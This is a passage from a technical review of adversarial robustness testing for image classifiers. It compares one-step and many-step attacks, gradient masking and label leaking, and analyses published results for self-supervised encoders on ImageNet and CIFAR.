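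Extra steps helped much less with a different objective. When Kurakin and colleagues' many-step attack aimed to raise the loss on the true class, it left 25.9% accuracy at 16/255. A small gap between one-step and many-step attacks is therefore weak evidence that the loss is close to linear, because both attacks may use the same ineffective objective.

### Ordinary curvature and gradient masking

In the worked example, the gradient is correct and useful everywhere. FGSM fails only because it moves too far without recomputing the gradient, and smaller steps solve the problem. Gradient masking is harder to deal with because the network's gradients point away from harmful images that exist within the budget, or give no direction at all. An attack can then fail even if it follows the gradients in small steps.

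Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can cause this. The defence may include an operation without a usable derivative, add randomness when it classifies an image, or use a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of the nine defences they examined from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference, seven relied on such effects. Their adapted attacks broke six completely and one partially.

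Training alone can also produce masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied a version of Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step adversarial examples. This training rewards a network for making the one-step attack fail, which the network can do by curving the loss surface near each image instead of becoming robust. The table compares the accuracy (%) of this network with that of the standard one at a budget of about 16/255.

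| Attack | Standard training | Training on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| One step | 30.4 | 73.4 |
| One step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 56.2 | 63.7 |
| Random move, then one step | 20.0 | 35.2 |
| Two steps | 13.7 | 41.7 |

On the standard network, as expected, two gradient steps do the most damage and an attack transferred from a different network does the least. On the second network, the transferred attack does more damage than the attack that uses the network's own gradient. A random move over half the budget, followed by one gradient step, also does more damage than two gradient steps. Close to the clean image, this network's gradient is a worse attack direction than a random one.

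Tramèr and colleagues trace this to sharp curvature in the loss very close to the clean images. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the many-step attack's loss on the standard network, but only 7% on the other network. The two attacks' perturbations were also less alike on the other network, where their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the standard network. The other network also had a larger average gradient, so the loss wasn't just flat near the images.

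The difference between curvature and masking is therefore partly one of degree. Even the standard network, at 19%, was a long way from linear at this budget. Qin and colleagues found a much sharper divide among networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When training used one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10, and with four or more it was around 0.1. On the cross-entropy scale, a loss of 10 means that the true class has a probability of about 0.00005, so an error of that size makes the linear prediction worthless. An error of 0.1 means that FGSM comes within 0.2 of the highest possible loss. (Qin and colleagues searched for the largest error with 50 gradient steps, so the true values of γ may be higher.)

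A large gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't enough to tell which problem a network has. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), an undefended ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, kept 43.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 and none under PGD. A network trained on one-step attacks kept 57.0% under FGSM and 3.0% under PGD. PGD removed almost all of the apparent robustness in both cases, though only the second network had learned to defeat the one-step attack.

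We can also compare the attacks by how the gradient changes along PGD's path. *SORA* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between the gradients at PGD's first two steps, and treats high similarity as a sign that one step could replace several. This is a reasonable test of whether the attacks will give similar results, but it doesn't measure robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) followed 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similarly aligned gradients. The number of steps before the first wrong prediction distinguished these networks better.

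### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues both trained and tested a network with FGSM, the attack raised its accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to 86.2% at 2/255 and 88.7% at 8/255.

This is called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable one-step perturbation, so a network that sees many of these perturbations during training can learn to infer the label from them. At least 12 of the 88.7 points must come from images that the network misclassifies without the perturbation.

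The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps, probably because its perturbations are then more varied. It also disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. A network trained and tested with the one-step attack towards the least likely class scored 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% under attack. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing with FGSM on the true label, and suggest using the network's predicted label instead.

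Label leaking can occur without raising accuracy on attacked images above accuracy on clean ones. On an adversarially trained MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier work, Kurakin and colleagues counted 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the attack caused so many other errors. A standard encoder is not trained on adversarial examples, so it could not have learned the pattern. Label leaking is therefore a concern mainly for robustly pretrained encoders and for heads trained on attacked images.

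### Masking in fully differentiable networks

Severe masking can occur even in networks without randomness, non-differentiable parts or one-step adversarial training. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced it by placing a small denoising network in front of a frozen classifier and training only the denoiser, using PGD examples, a very low learning rate and at most one pass through the data. The denoiser is an ordinary convolutional network with a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients pass through.

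The combined network kept the classifier's clean accuracy and appeared extremely robust. The table gives accuracy (%) for two of the combinations. "PGD" means PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, and Square Attack is the gradient-free part of AutoAttack.

| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 82 |
| PGD | 88 | 79 |
| AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | 75 | 48 |
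| Square Attack | 1 | 21 |
| PGD that bypasses the denoiser's gradient | 0 | 0 |

The last attack relies on the denoiser barely changing the image. It computes the gradient of the classifier alone and uses it to attack the whole network. Ten steps with this gradient, restarted five times, fooled the network on every image. Fifty steps with the gradient of the whole network had hardly any effect, because the steps went in the wrong direction, not because there were too few of them.

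The samples were small, at 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNet, but the differences are far too large for that to matter. Boytsov and colleagues also report that the recipe worked on every dataset and type of network they tried. An evaluator therefore can't rule out gradient masking just by checking that every layer has a derivative. But the results don't suggest that standard encoders mask their gradients, since the denoiser needed its own adversarial training.

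Ordinary training can cause a milder problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports gradients of exactly zero in undefended networks that classify images of ballot marks. The networks were so confident that limited numerical precision rounded their two class probabilities to 1 and 0. PGD can't move a pixel whose gradient is zero. A modified DLR loss, which uses the class scores instead of the probabilities, solved this. On another of the networks, Auto-PGD's results didn't change consistently in one direction as the budget grew, so adapting the step size doesn't guarantee that they will.

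### Checks for a failed attack

Several of these failures produce results that would be impossible with an ideal attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned these results into a list of checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The table gives the main warning signs and why each one points to a problem with the attack.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a failed attack |
|---|---|
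| Accuracy rises with a larger budget | The larger budget includes every image that the smaller one allows |
| Accuracy rises with more steps | The attack could have kept its best image from the shorter run |
| One step beats many steps | A many-step attack has more gradients to guide it |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | An attacker who has the weights can also run the black-box attack |
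| Random changes fool the network where PGD fails | Harmful images exist, and the gradients didn't lead to them |
| Accuracy stays above guessing at half the full pixel range | This budget lets an attacker turn any image plain grey |

Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps. If accuracy falls, the shorter attack had not converged and so overstated robustness, but the fall doesn't indicate masking. They expect white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They say that attacks with very few steps can work but need much more care.

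These comparisons are more useful when made image by image. Suppose PGD fools a network on 70 of 100 images and a black-box attack fools it on 60. PGD is stronger on average, but if 15 of those 60 are images on which PGD failed, robust accuracy is at most 15%, not the 30% measured with PGD alone.

No single check is enough. In the worked example with ε = 1 and a step size of 2, extra steps only revisit the same two points, so doubling the number of steps changes nothing and the attack appears to have converged. Comparing budgets exposes the failure, because the same attack succeeds at the smaller budget of ε = 0.25. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still finds no single procedure that handles masking in all settings.

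A many-step attack can also lose to FGSM, which takes one step, if it reports only its last image, even if an earlier one fooled the network. The remedy is to keep the successful image. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a defence that broke after one line of its code was corrected. Sabre's developers argued that many-step attacks would beat one-step attacks if they stopped changing an image once the network misclassified it.

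### What happens when evaluators fix the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated checks of this kind. They defined six indicators, which detect:

- gradients that are zero or impossible to compute
- a loss that varies erratically around the image
- a successful image that the attack found and then discarded
- a loss that was still improving when the attack stopped
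- an attack that fools a simplified copy of the network but not the network itself
- an attack that fails even with no limit on the budget

They applied the indicators to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each, and repaired the attacks accordingly. Every original evaluation had a problem that at least one indicator detected.

| Defence | Main problems with the original attack | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
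|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unusable gradients | 95 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | Erratic loss, discarded successes | 67 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Erratic loss, discarded successes, too few steps | 32 | 0 |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | Too few steps | 48 | 0 |
| "Turning a weakness into a strength" | Very small gradients, no convergence | 77 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74 | 1 |
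| Deep neural rejection | No convergence, trapped in the "reject" class | 75 | 3 |

On average, accuracy fell from 67% to 2%. The ensemble is the closest case to few-step PGD on a standard encoder, because the only problem with its original evaluation was that the attack used too few steps. Raising the number from ten to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to zero.

PGD also often found a successful image and then discarded it. This happened for 23% of the test images in the original attack on k-winners-take-all and for 33% in the attack on the random transformations. Pintor and colleagues traced the error to the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks), which returned the last image instead of the best one.

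Pintor and colleagues deliberately chose defences whose original results others had already shown to be wrong, so the seven failures out of seven can't be used to estimate how often evaluations go wrong. The experiment shows that the indicators detect known failures. They also flagged no problems in two sound evaluations, one of a standard network with 0% accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%.

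One indicator of incomplete optimisation needs adjusting for few-step attacks. It is triggered when more than 1% of the total improvement in the loss comes in the last ten steps. An attack of ten steps or fewer makes all of its improvement in those steps, so any progress triggers the indicator. Running the attack for longer is a more informative test of whether optimisation is complete.

Pintor and colleagues also tested six more recent defences with Auto-PGD. All six triggered the indicator for attacks that fail even with an unlimited perturbation budget, five of them on two to five of the ten images tested and the sixth on all ten. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable, but they didn't repair the attacks and show that accuracy fell, so the evidence is weaker than for the first seven defences. An attack can also fail with an unlimited budget and still work well at 8/255,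 just as FGSM in the worked example fails at ε = 1 but finds the best point at 0.25.

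## What happens to the same encoders as the budget and the number of steps change?

The most direct evidence comes from Çağatan and colleagues, who compared seven self-supervised encoders and a supervised one in work presented at a computer-vision conference in October 2025. They attacked all eight at two budgets, with one, 20 and 40 steps. On ImageNet, the number of steps hardly mattered at the smaller budget. At the larger one, accuracy was 6% to 18% with one step (FGSM) and 1.5% or less with 20. A few results would be impossible with an ideal attack, and a step size that doesn't suit the budget may explain them.

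### Eight encoders and seven attacks

All eight encoders are ResNet-50s, convolutional networks with 50 layers and about 23.5 million parameters. Seven are self-supervised: Barlow Twins, BYOL, DINO, SimCLR, SwAV, VICReg and MoCo v3. MoCo v3 is a later version of MoCo that drops the queue of stored features and adds a predictor like BYOL's. The eighth is PyTorch's standard supervised ResNet-50. All were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, and none was trained on adversarial examples. The shared architecture and data make this a cleaner comparison than most, though pretraining still differs in details such as image augmentation and batch size.

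Çağatan and colleagues used published linear heads for five of the self-supervised encoders. They found only encoder weights for Barlow Twins and VICReg, so they trained those heads themselves with the official code, which lowered accuracy by about 2%. The supervised network's encoder and head were trained together on the labels.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy list their attack settings in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They use FGSM with budgets of 0.25 and 1, PGD with the same two budgets and either 20 or 40 steps, and PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 40 steps. They give no units, but the ℓ∞ budgets must be in grey levels (0.25/255 and 1/255), because a budget of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale would let the attacker replace the whole image.

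The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 must be on the 0 to 1 scale. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.38 on a 224 by 224 pixel image. If the ℓ2 budget were 0.5/255, the largest change it allowed would be about 1/190 of that, yet the ℓ2 attack did far more damage than the ℓ∞ attacks at 0.25/255. One column of the settings table therefore mixes two scales.

### Results on ImageNet

The table gives accuracy (%) on ImageNet. The number after "PGD" is the number of steps.

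| Encoder | Clean | FGSM, 0.25/255 | PGD-20, 0.25/255 | PGD-40, 0.25/255 | FGSM, 1/255 | PGD-20, 1/255 | PGD-40, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.57 | 42.67 | 42.39 | 42.56 | 15.53 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 71.26 | 42.42 | 42.41 | 42.60 | 18.11 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.20 | 42.41 | 42.38 | 42.60 | 18.11 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| BYOL | 74.57 | 39.41 | 39.63 | 39.82 | 13.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
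| Supervised | 76.13 | 38.83 | 35.26 | 35.39 | 12.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| SwAV | 75.27 | 24.71 | 26.48 | 26.73 | 6.35 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| DINO | 75.28 | 24.68 | 25.65 | 25.85 | 5.66 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| SimCLR | 68.90 | 24.29 | 26.60 | 26.79 | 8.84 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

At 0.25/255, FGSM and PGD-20 differ by less than 0.3 points for MoCo v3, VICReg, Barlow Twins and BYOL. The supervised network has the largest difference, 3.6 points. We would expect small differences if the loss is close to linear within such a small budget.

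At a budget of 1/255, Barlow Twins classifies 18% of the images correctly under FGSM, about a quarter of its clean accuracy, but only 1.5% under PGD-20. FGSM therefore overstates robust accuracy at this budget by at least 16 points for Barlow Twins and at least 5 for DINO. Because the error differs between encoders, an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a constant.

The encoders' ranking barely changes. MoCo v3, VICReg and Barlow Twins are always the top three, followed by BYOL and then the supervised network, with SwAV, DINO and SimCLR at the bottom. The rank correlation between the PGD-20 results at budgets of 0.25/255 and 1/255 is 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. The ℓ2 attack produces the same grouping, with accuracies from 5.18% for Barlow Twins down to 0.67% for DINO.

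Clean accuracy predicts this order poorly. DINO and SwAV have the highest clean accuracies among the self-supervised encoders but the two lowest accuracies under PGD-20. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which are among the strongest under attack, have lower clean accuracy than every other encoder except SimCLR.

Within the groups, the order depends on the attack. SimCLR is last under FGSM at 0.25/255 but ahead of SwAV and DINO under PGD-20. The number of steps also affects the size of the gaps. BYOL is 0.6 points ahead of the supervised network under FGSM at 0.25/255 and 4.4 points ahead under PGD-20, so the two would look about equal in an evaluation that used only FGSM.

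Barlow Twins and VICReg have suspiciously similar accuracies, differing by 0.06 points on clean images and by at most 0.03 under each of the seven attacks. Two separately trained encoders would normally misclassify different images, so chance alone would usually separate their scores by more than this, even with 50,000 test images. One possible reason is that both columns come from the same weights. Until someone checks, it is safer to count the two columns as one result than as independent evidence that decorrelation methods are robust.

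### Floor and ceiling effects

The gap between the best and worst encoders under PGD-20 shrinks from 16.8 points at a budget of 0.25/255 to 1.3 points at 1/255. This is a floor effect. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so when an attack succeeds on nearly every image, all the scores end up close together. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that the encoders become more alike. At very small budgets there is a ceiling effect, because the attack changes few predictions and the scores stay close to clean accuracy.

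Suppose encoders A and B both have 75% clean accuracy. For each image that A classifies correctly, the smallest change that causes an error is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8/255. For B, the range is 0 to 0.5/255. A is more robust, but how clearly an evaluation shows this depends on the budget.

| Budget | Accuracy of A (%) | Accuracy of B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05/255 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 2.8 |
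| 0.25/255 | 51.6 | 37.5 | 14.1 |
| 0.5/255 | 28.1 | 0 | 28.1 |
| 1/255 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The encoders are the same in every row, but testing only at 1/255 shows no difference between them, while testing only at 0.05/255 shows a small one.

When two encoders' accuracies are close to zero, the ratio between them can also grow while the gap shrinks. On ImageNet at 0.25/255, VICReg's accuracy under PGD-20 is 1.7 times DINO's. At 1/255 it is more than eight times DINO's, although the gap has shrunk to 1.3 percentage points. If the attack used all 50,000 validation images, VICReg still classified about 750 correctly and DINO about 90, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

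A greater concern is whether the attack missed more images on one encoder than on another. At 1/255, doubling the steps from 20 to 40 fooled each network on another 20% to 24% of the images it still classified correctly after 20 steps. The 20-step attack had therefore not converged, and the 40-step attack may not have either. If further steps fooled the networks on similar shares of the remaining images, the order would hold. But a gap of a few tenths of a point would disappear if the attack worked slightly better on one encoder.

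When an attack pushes accuracy close to zero, it can also hide the benefits of changes to pretraining. Çağatan and colleagues tested SwAV encoders trained for between 100 and 800 epochs, or passes through the data. Under PGD-20 at 0.25/255, accuracy rose steadily with longer training, from 18.9% to 26.5%, a gain more than twice as large as the gain in clean accuracy. At 1/255, it fell from 0.31% to 0.18%. Similarly, a BYOL encoder trained without colour distortions was 14 points behind standard BYOL at 0.25/255, but at 1/255 the two scored 0.68% and 0.65%.

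### The useful range depends on the dataset

Çağatan and colleagues also trained linear probes on nine other datasets and ran the same attacks. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy (%) among the eight encoders.

| Dataset | Clean | PGD-20, 0.25/255 | PGD-20, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.90 to 76.13 | 25.65 to 42.41 | 0.18 to 1.50 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 89.10 to 92.89 | 58.96 to 79.35 | 1.64 to 17.17 |
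| DTD (textures) | 72.13 to 79.97 | 39.31 to 51.65 | 2.13 to 6.91 |
| Pets | 83.23 to 92.06 | 43.00 to 71.07 | 0 to 2.96 |
| Flowers | 90.57 to 95.23 | 36.97 to 66.03 | 0 to 1.65 |
| Food | 67.24 to 78.42 | 11.30 to 28.54 | 0 to 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.98 to 94.67 | 21.04 to 36.92 | 0 to 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.97 to 80.19 | 8.92 to 20.98 | 0 to 0.12 |
| Cars | 43.81 to 65.62 | 1.60 to 15.30 | 0 to 0.19 |
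| Aircraft | 44.89 to 60.25 | 1.61 to 10.96 | 0 to 0.64 |

At a budget of 1/255, every encoder has zero or near-zero accuracy on most of these datasets, but on Caltech-101 the best encoder keeps 17%. On Aircraft and Cars, some encoders are already close to zero at 0.25/255. These two tasks require distinguishing between models of aircraft or cars, so small changes to the features may be enough to cause an error.

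Caltech-101 also shows that comparing two encoders at a single budget can be misleading. At 0.25/255, DINO and SimCLR are nearly level, at 65.6% and 64.9%, but at 1/255 DINO keeps 2.2% and SimCLR 11.1%. If these measurements are close to the true values, DINO is slightly more robust to very small changes and SimCLR is much more robust to larger ones.

When accuracy is close to zero, the ranking of the encoders can be meaningless. On Aircraft, SwAV, SimCLR and the supervised network are the bottom three under PGD-20 at 0.25/255 but the top three at 1/255. SwAV ranks first at 1/255 with 0.64%, which is about 21 of the 3,333 test images, while Barlow Twins' 0.06% is two images. A few images on which the gradients happen not to help the attack could produce this order.

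Kowalczuk and colleagues found scores of exactly zero for DINO and DINOv2 at 8/255, which is an extreme case of the floor effect. Scores here are already close to zero at 1/255, an eighth of that budget.

### CIFAR-10: accuracy that rises with the budget

On CIFAR-10, increasing the FGSM budget from 0.25/255 to 1/255 raised accuracy for all seven self-supervised encoders. The table gives the linear-probe results (%).

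| Encoder | FGSM, 0.25/255 | FGSM, 1/255 | PGD-20, 0.25/255 | PGD-20, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 32.95 | 53.83 | 34.76 | 0.02 |
| BYOL | 31.04 | 50.24 | 29.20 | 0 |
| DINO | 27.57 | 52.58 | 22.25 | 0 |
| MoCo v3 | 33.04 | 52.51 | 35.16 | 0 |
| SimCLR | 37.86 | 59.88 | 23.51 | 0.03 |
| SwAV | 19.38 | 47.54 | 21.04 | 0 |
| VICReg | 33.04 | 53.94 | 34.64 | 0.01 |
| Supervised | 42.84 | 29.71 | 36.92 | 0 |

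The increases range from 19 to 28 points. True robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, since an attacker with a budget of 1/255 could reuse the adversarial images from 0.25/255 and reduce Barlow Twins to 33%. PGD-20 at 1/255 fools the network on nearly every image, so the FGSM result is misleading.

FGSM moves the image in the same direction at both budgets, but four times as far at the larger one. For Barlow Twins, the accuracies imply that on at least 21% of the test images the shorter move causes an error and the longer one doesn't. FGSM overshoots in the same way in the one-pixel example. The rise in accuracy is far larger than on Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 network, where it was only 2.3 points.

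Overshooting doesn't explain why the supervised network behaves differently. Its accuracy falls by 13 points, as expected. The same difference appears on CIFAR-100, where FGSM accuracy rises by 10 to 18 points for the self-supervised encoders and falls by 6 points for the supervised one, so a typing error in a single table is unlikely. On the other seven transfer datasets and ImageNet, FGSM accuracy falls for every encoder as the budget grows.

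CIFAR images are smaller than the photographs in the other datasets, and evaluators usually have to enlarge them for encoders like these. Enlarging makes the images smooth and blurry, unlike those the encoders learned from, and the loss may curve more sharply around them. Another possible explanation is a problem in the code that prepares the images. Çağatan and colleagues don't comment on the reversal, and their tables aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

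Raising the FGSM budget from 0.25/255 to 1/255 moves the supervised network from the most accurate of the eight encoders to the least accurate, almost 18 points behind the next one. At 1/255, PGD-20 gives no evidence that self-supervision makes features much more robust on CIFAR-10, though someone who ran only FGSM at that budget would conclude that it does.

One and 20 steps give similar results on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, even at the smaller budget and with the same frozen encoders. On CIFAR-10 at 0.25/255, SimCLR drops from second place with 37.9% under FGSM to sixth with 23.5% under PGD-20. DINO loses 5 points and the supervised network loses 6, while Barlow Twins, MoCo v3, SwAV and VICReg gain about 2 points each.

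The supplement's detailed tables can't show whether fine-tuning removes the reversal. For at least five fine-tuned datasets, including CIFAR-10, the FGSM and PGD rows are identical to the linear-probe results for Aircraft, almost certainly because of a copying mistake.

### Extra steps that weaken the attack

The ImageNet results at 0.25/255 fail two of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend. PGD-40 leaves higher accuracy than PGD-20 for all eight encoders, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. PGD-20 also leaves higher accuracy than FGSM for BYOL, DINO, SwAV and SimCLR. The difference is 0.2 points for BYOL and 2.3 for SimCLR.

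The rise in accuracy from 20 to 40 steps is small, but random variation between runs would raise accuracy for some encoders and lower it for others. The supplement also has ImageNet results for 11 other ResNet-50 checkpoints: earlier versions of MoCo, shorter training runs of MoCo v3 and SwAV, and BYOL encoders with different augmentations or batch sizes. Accuracy at 0.25/255 was higher with 40 steps than with 20 for ten of these and unchanged for the other. So none of the 19 checkpoints became less accurate when the number of steps doubled.

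PGD-20 was weaker than FGSM on 11 of the 19 checkpoints. These included the nine least robust checkpoints, which had accuracy below 25% under FGSM at 0.25/255. On those nine, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.3 points higher under PGD-20 than under FGSM. PGD-20 was weaker on only two of the other ten, by about 0.2 points each.

At 1/255, the eight main encoders pass both checks, because PGD-20 is far stronger than FGSM and 40 steps are slightly stronger than 20. Two of the extra checkpoints fail, because their accuracy rose when the number of steps went from 20 to 40. The accuracy of MoCo v3 pretrained for 100 epochs rose from 0.49% to 1.75%, and that of MoCo v3 pretrained for 300 epochs rose from 0.09% to 1.22%. These changes are large for scores so close to zero, and they may be recording errors, given the copied rows elsewhere in the supplement.

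The failures at 0.25/255 are much smaller than those on CIFAR-10 and would hardly change the ranking, but they make the close agreement between FGSM and PGD harder to interpret. If PGD was working well, the agreement suggests that one step was enough and that 42% is close to MoCo v3's robust accuracy at this budget. Otherwise, the two attacks may agree because they share a weakness, and robust accuracy could be lower than 42%.

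### The missing step size

The supplement lists the budget, number of steps and norm for each attack, but not the step size. Çağatan and colleagues ran these attacks with Torchattacks, where the default PGD step size is 2/255. The default doesn't shrink with the budget, so if they kept the default, the step size would be twice the budget at 1/255 and eight times the budget at 0.25/255. Pintor and colleagues also found that the PGD code in Torchattacks, among other libraries, returns the last image instead of the best one.

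The conference page for Çağatan and colleagues' paper links to the supplement but not to any code, and it is unknown whether the study used this default. If it did, that would explain several of the odd results.

With steps this large, PGD only jumps between corners of the allowed box. Torchattacks doesn't save successful attacks along the way, so a later jump can undo one. There is therefore no reason for 40 steps to work better than 20, or for 20 to work better than one.

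On ImageNet at 0.25/255, accuracy rose when PGD went from 20 to 40 steps, which is not what we would expect if the step size were too small. In that case, PGD-20 might be a weaker attack than FGSM because its pixels never reached the edge of the budget, but 40 steps would move them further and lower the accuracy.

The default step size is at least twice the budget at both 0.25/255 and 1/255, so it would cause the same jumping at both. Yet at 1/255, PGD-20 is much stronger than FGSM, and using 40 steps usually helps. The default step size can therefore be the cause only if jumping weakens the attack more at the smaller budget.

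This is plausible. If the loss is nearly linear, FGSM at 0.25/255 is already close to the best a gradient attack can do, so extra steps can gain little. Many images are also close to the decision boundary, where a slightly worse final jump can restore the correct prediction. At 1/255, recomputing the gradient helps a great deal, and most images end up so far past the boundary that an imperfect last jump makes no difference. Croce and Hein's experiments also show that steps of twice the budget can work fairly well on some networks. But none of this explains why accuracy at 0.25/255 drifted upwards between 20 and 40 steps on almost every checkpoint, rather than staying level or moving in both directions.

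An unsuitable ℓ∞ step size could have changed the ImageNet encoders' accuracies and their order within each group, but it is unlikely to have created the groups themselves. The encoders fell into the same groups under the ℓ2 attack, which had a reasonable step size if the study used the Torchattacks defaults throughout. The default for ℓ2 PGD is 0.2, which is 40% of the study's ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

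Rerunning the attacks would take little compute and would settle whether the default step size was the cause. If it was, PGD-20 at 0.25/255 with steps of a quarter of the budget should be stronger than FGSM on SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, and 40 steps should be at least as strong as 20. Torchattacks also includes Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size, so the comparison wouldn't require another library. If accuracy at 0.25/255 stayed about the same under Auto-PGD, the published figures would be sound despite the failed checks. If it fell by several points, the original attack would have overstated the encoders' robustness, probably by a different amount for each.

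## Can a stronger attack reverse the order of two encoders?

A stronger attack can reverse the order of two encoders. On ImageNet at a budget of 1/255, MAE is well ahead of DINO under FGSM, but DINO is ahead under 20-step PGD. This reversal is too large to be chance. In a project at the Indian Institute of Science, DINOv2 led MoCo v3 by six points under PGD but trailed it slightly under AutoAttack. The slight deficit could be chance, but the loss of the six-point lead almost certainly isn't.

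### MAE and DINO swap places

Çağatan and colleagues also attacked vision transformers on ImageNet, with the same budgets and numbers of steps as for the ResNets. The small transformers are about the size of a ResNet-50, and the base ones have about four times as many parameters. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Encoder | Clean | FGSM, 0.25/255 | PGD-20, 0.25/255 | FGSM, 1/255 | PGD-20, 1/255 | PGD-40, 1/255 |
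|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, base | 77.99 | 58.36 | 57.88 | 22.17 | 8.58 | 8.36 |
| MoCo v3, base | 76.66 | 46.69 | 45.06 | 13.21 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| DINOv2, base | 84.42 | 52.25 | 48.53 | 14.16 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| MAE | 83.58 | 56.72 | 45.13 | 41.61 | 2.73 | 1.92 |
| DINO, small | 76.95 | 51.42 | 50.98 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 3.84 |
| MoCo v3, small | 73.21 | 34.63 | 33.35 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| DINOv2, small | 81.33 | 43.00 | 38.84 | 6.05 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

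Under FGSM at 1/255, MAE keeps 41.6% accuracy, almost twice as much as the base DINO transformer. Under PGD-20, it keeps only 2.7%, compared with DINO's 8.6%. The order reverses because FGSM fools only about half as many images as PGD-20 does on MAE, but 80% as many on DINO.

At 0.25/255 the order doesn't change, but going from one step to 20 lowers MAE's accuracy by 11.6 points and DINO's by only 0.5. The two encoders are almost level under FGSM but nearly 13 points apart under PGD-20. Since the error of a one-step attack tends to grow with the budget, this result was already a reason to distrust MAE's FGSM score at 1/255.

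MAE also swaps places with the base DINOv2 model at 0.25/255. FGSM puts MAE 4.5 points ahead, and PGD-20 puts it 3.4 points behind.

The step size is unknown here too, but it probably doesn't explain DINO's lead over MAE. The ℓ2 attack, for which the Torchattacks default step size is reasonable, leaves DINO with 22.6% and MAE with 3.4%. The gradient-free Square Attack, whose budget Çağatan and colleagues don't state, leaves them with 2.8% and 0.1%.

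### Why this doesn't rank the pretraining methods

The MAE and DINO networks compared here differ in more than their pretraining. Çağatan and colleagues attacked a linear probe on DINO but a fine-tuned MAE, because MAE does poorly with a linear probe. They describe the fine-tuning as partial, but MAE's clean accuracy of 83.58% matches the 83.6% that Scardecchia lists for a fully fine-tuned MAE.

Either way, the encoder's weights changed after pretraining, which could explain the high FGSM score. Çağatan and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised SwAV's accuracy under FGSM from 19.4% to 79.9% on CIFAR-10 at 0.25/255. Separating the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning would require attacking MAE and DINO both as linear probes and after fine-tuning.

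DINOv2 is also hard to compare with the others because its training set had more than 100 times as many images as ImageNet, and its developers trained the small and base versions to imitate the largest one. Despite its extra data and higher clean accuracy, the base model was no more robust than DINO in these tests. Under PGD-20 at 1/255, its accuracy was less than a tenth of DINO's.

The results for the small DINO transformer at 1/255 are hard to believe. Accuracy is 0.97% with one step, 0.00% with 20 and 3.84% with 40. If the test used all 50,000 validation images, the network misclassified at least 1,900 of them after 20 steps but classified them correctly after 40. The small MoCo v3 transformer shows the same pattern to a lesser degree.

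A recording error is one possible explanation. Under the ℓ2 attack, the small DINO transformer keeps 13.6%, more than any other encoder in the table except the base DINO, so 3.84% looks more plausible than zero. At 1/255, it would rank second if the figure is 3.84% but tie for last if it is 0.00%, so its position is unknown until someone repeats the attack.

### DINOv2 and MoCo v3 under AutoAttack

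Parmar, in *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, attacked linear probes on larger transformers, using ImageNet and a budget of 1/255.

| Encoder | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Giant | 12.12 | 3.28 | 73% |
| MoCo v3-Large | 5.98 | 3.88 | 35% |

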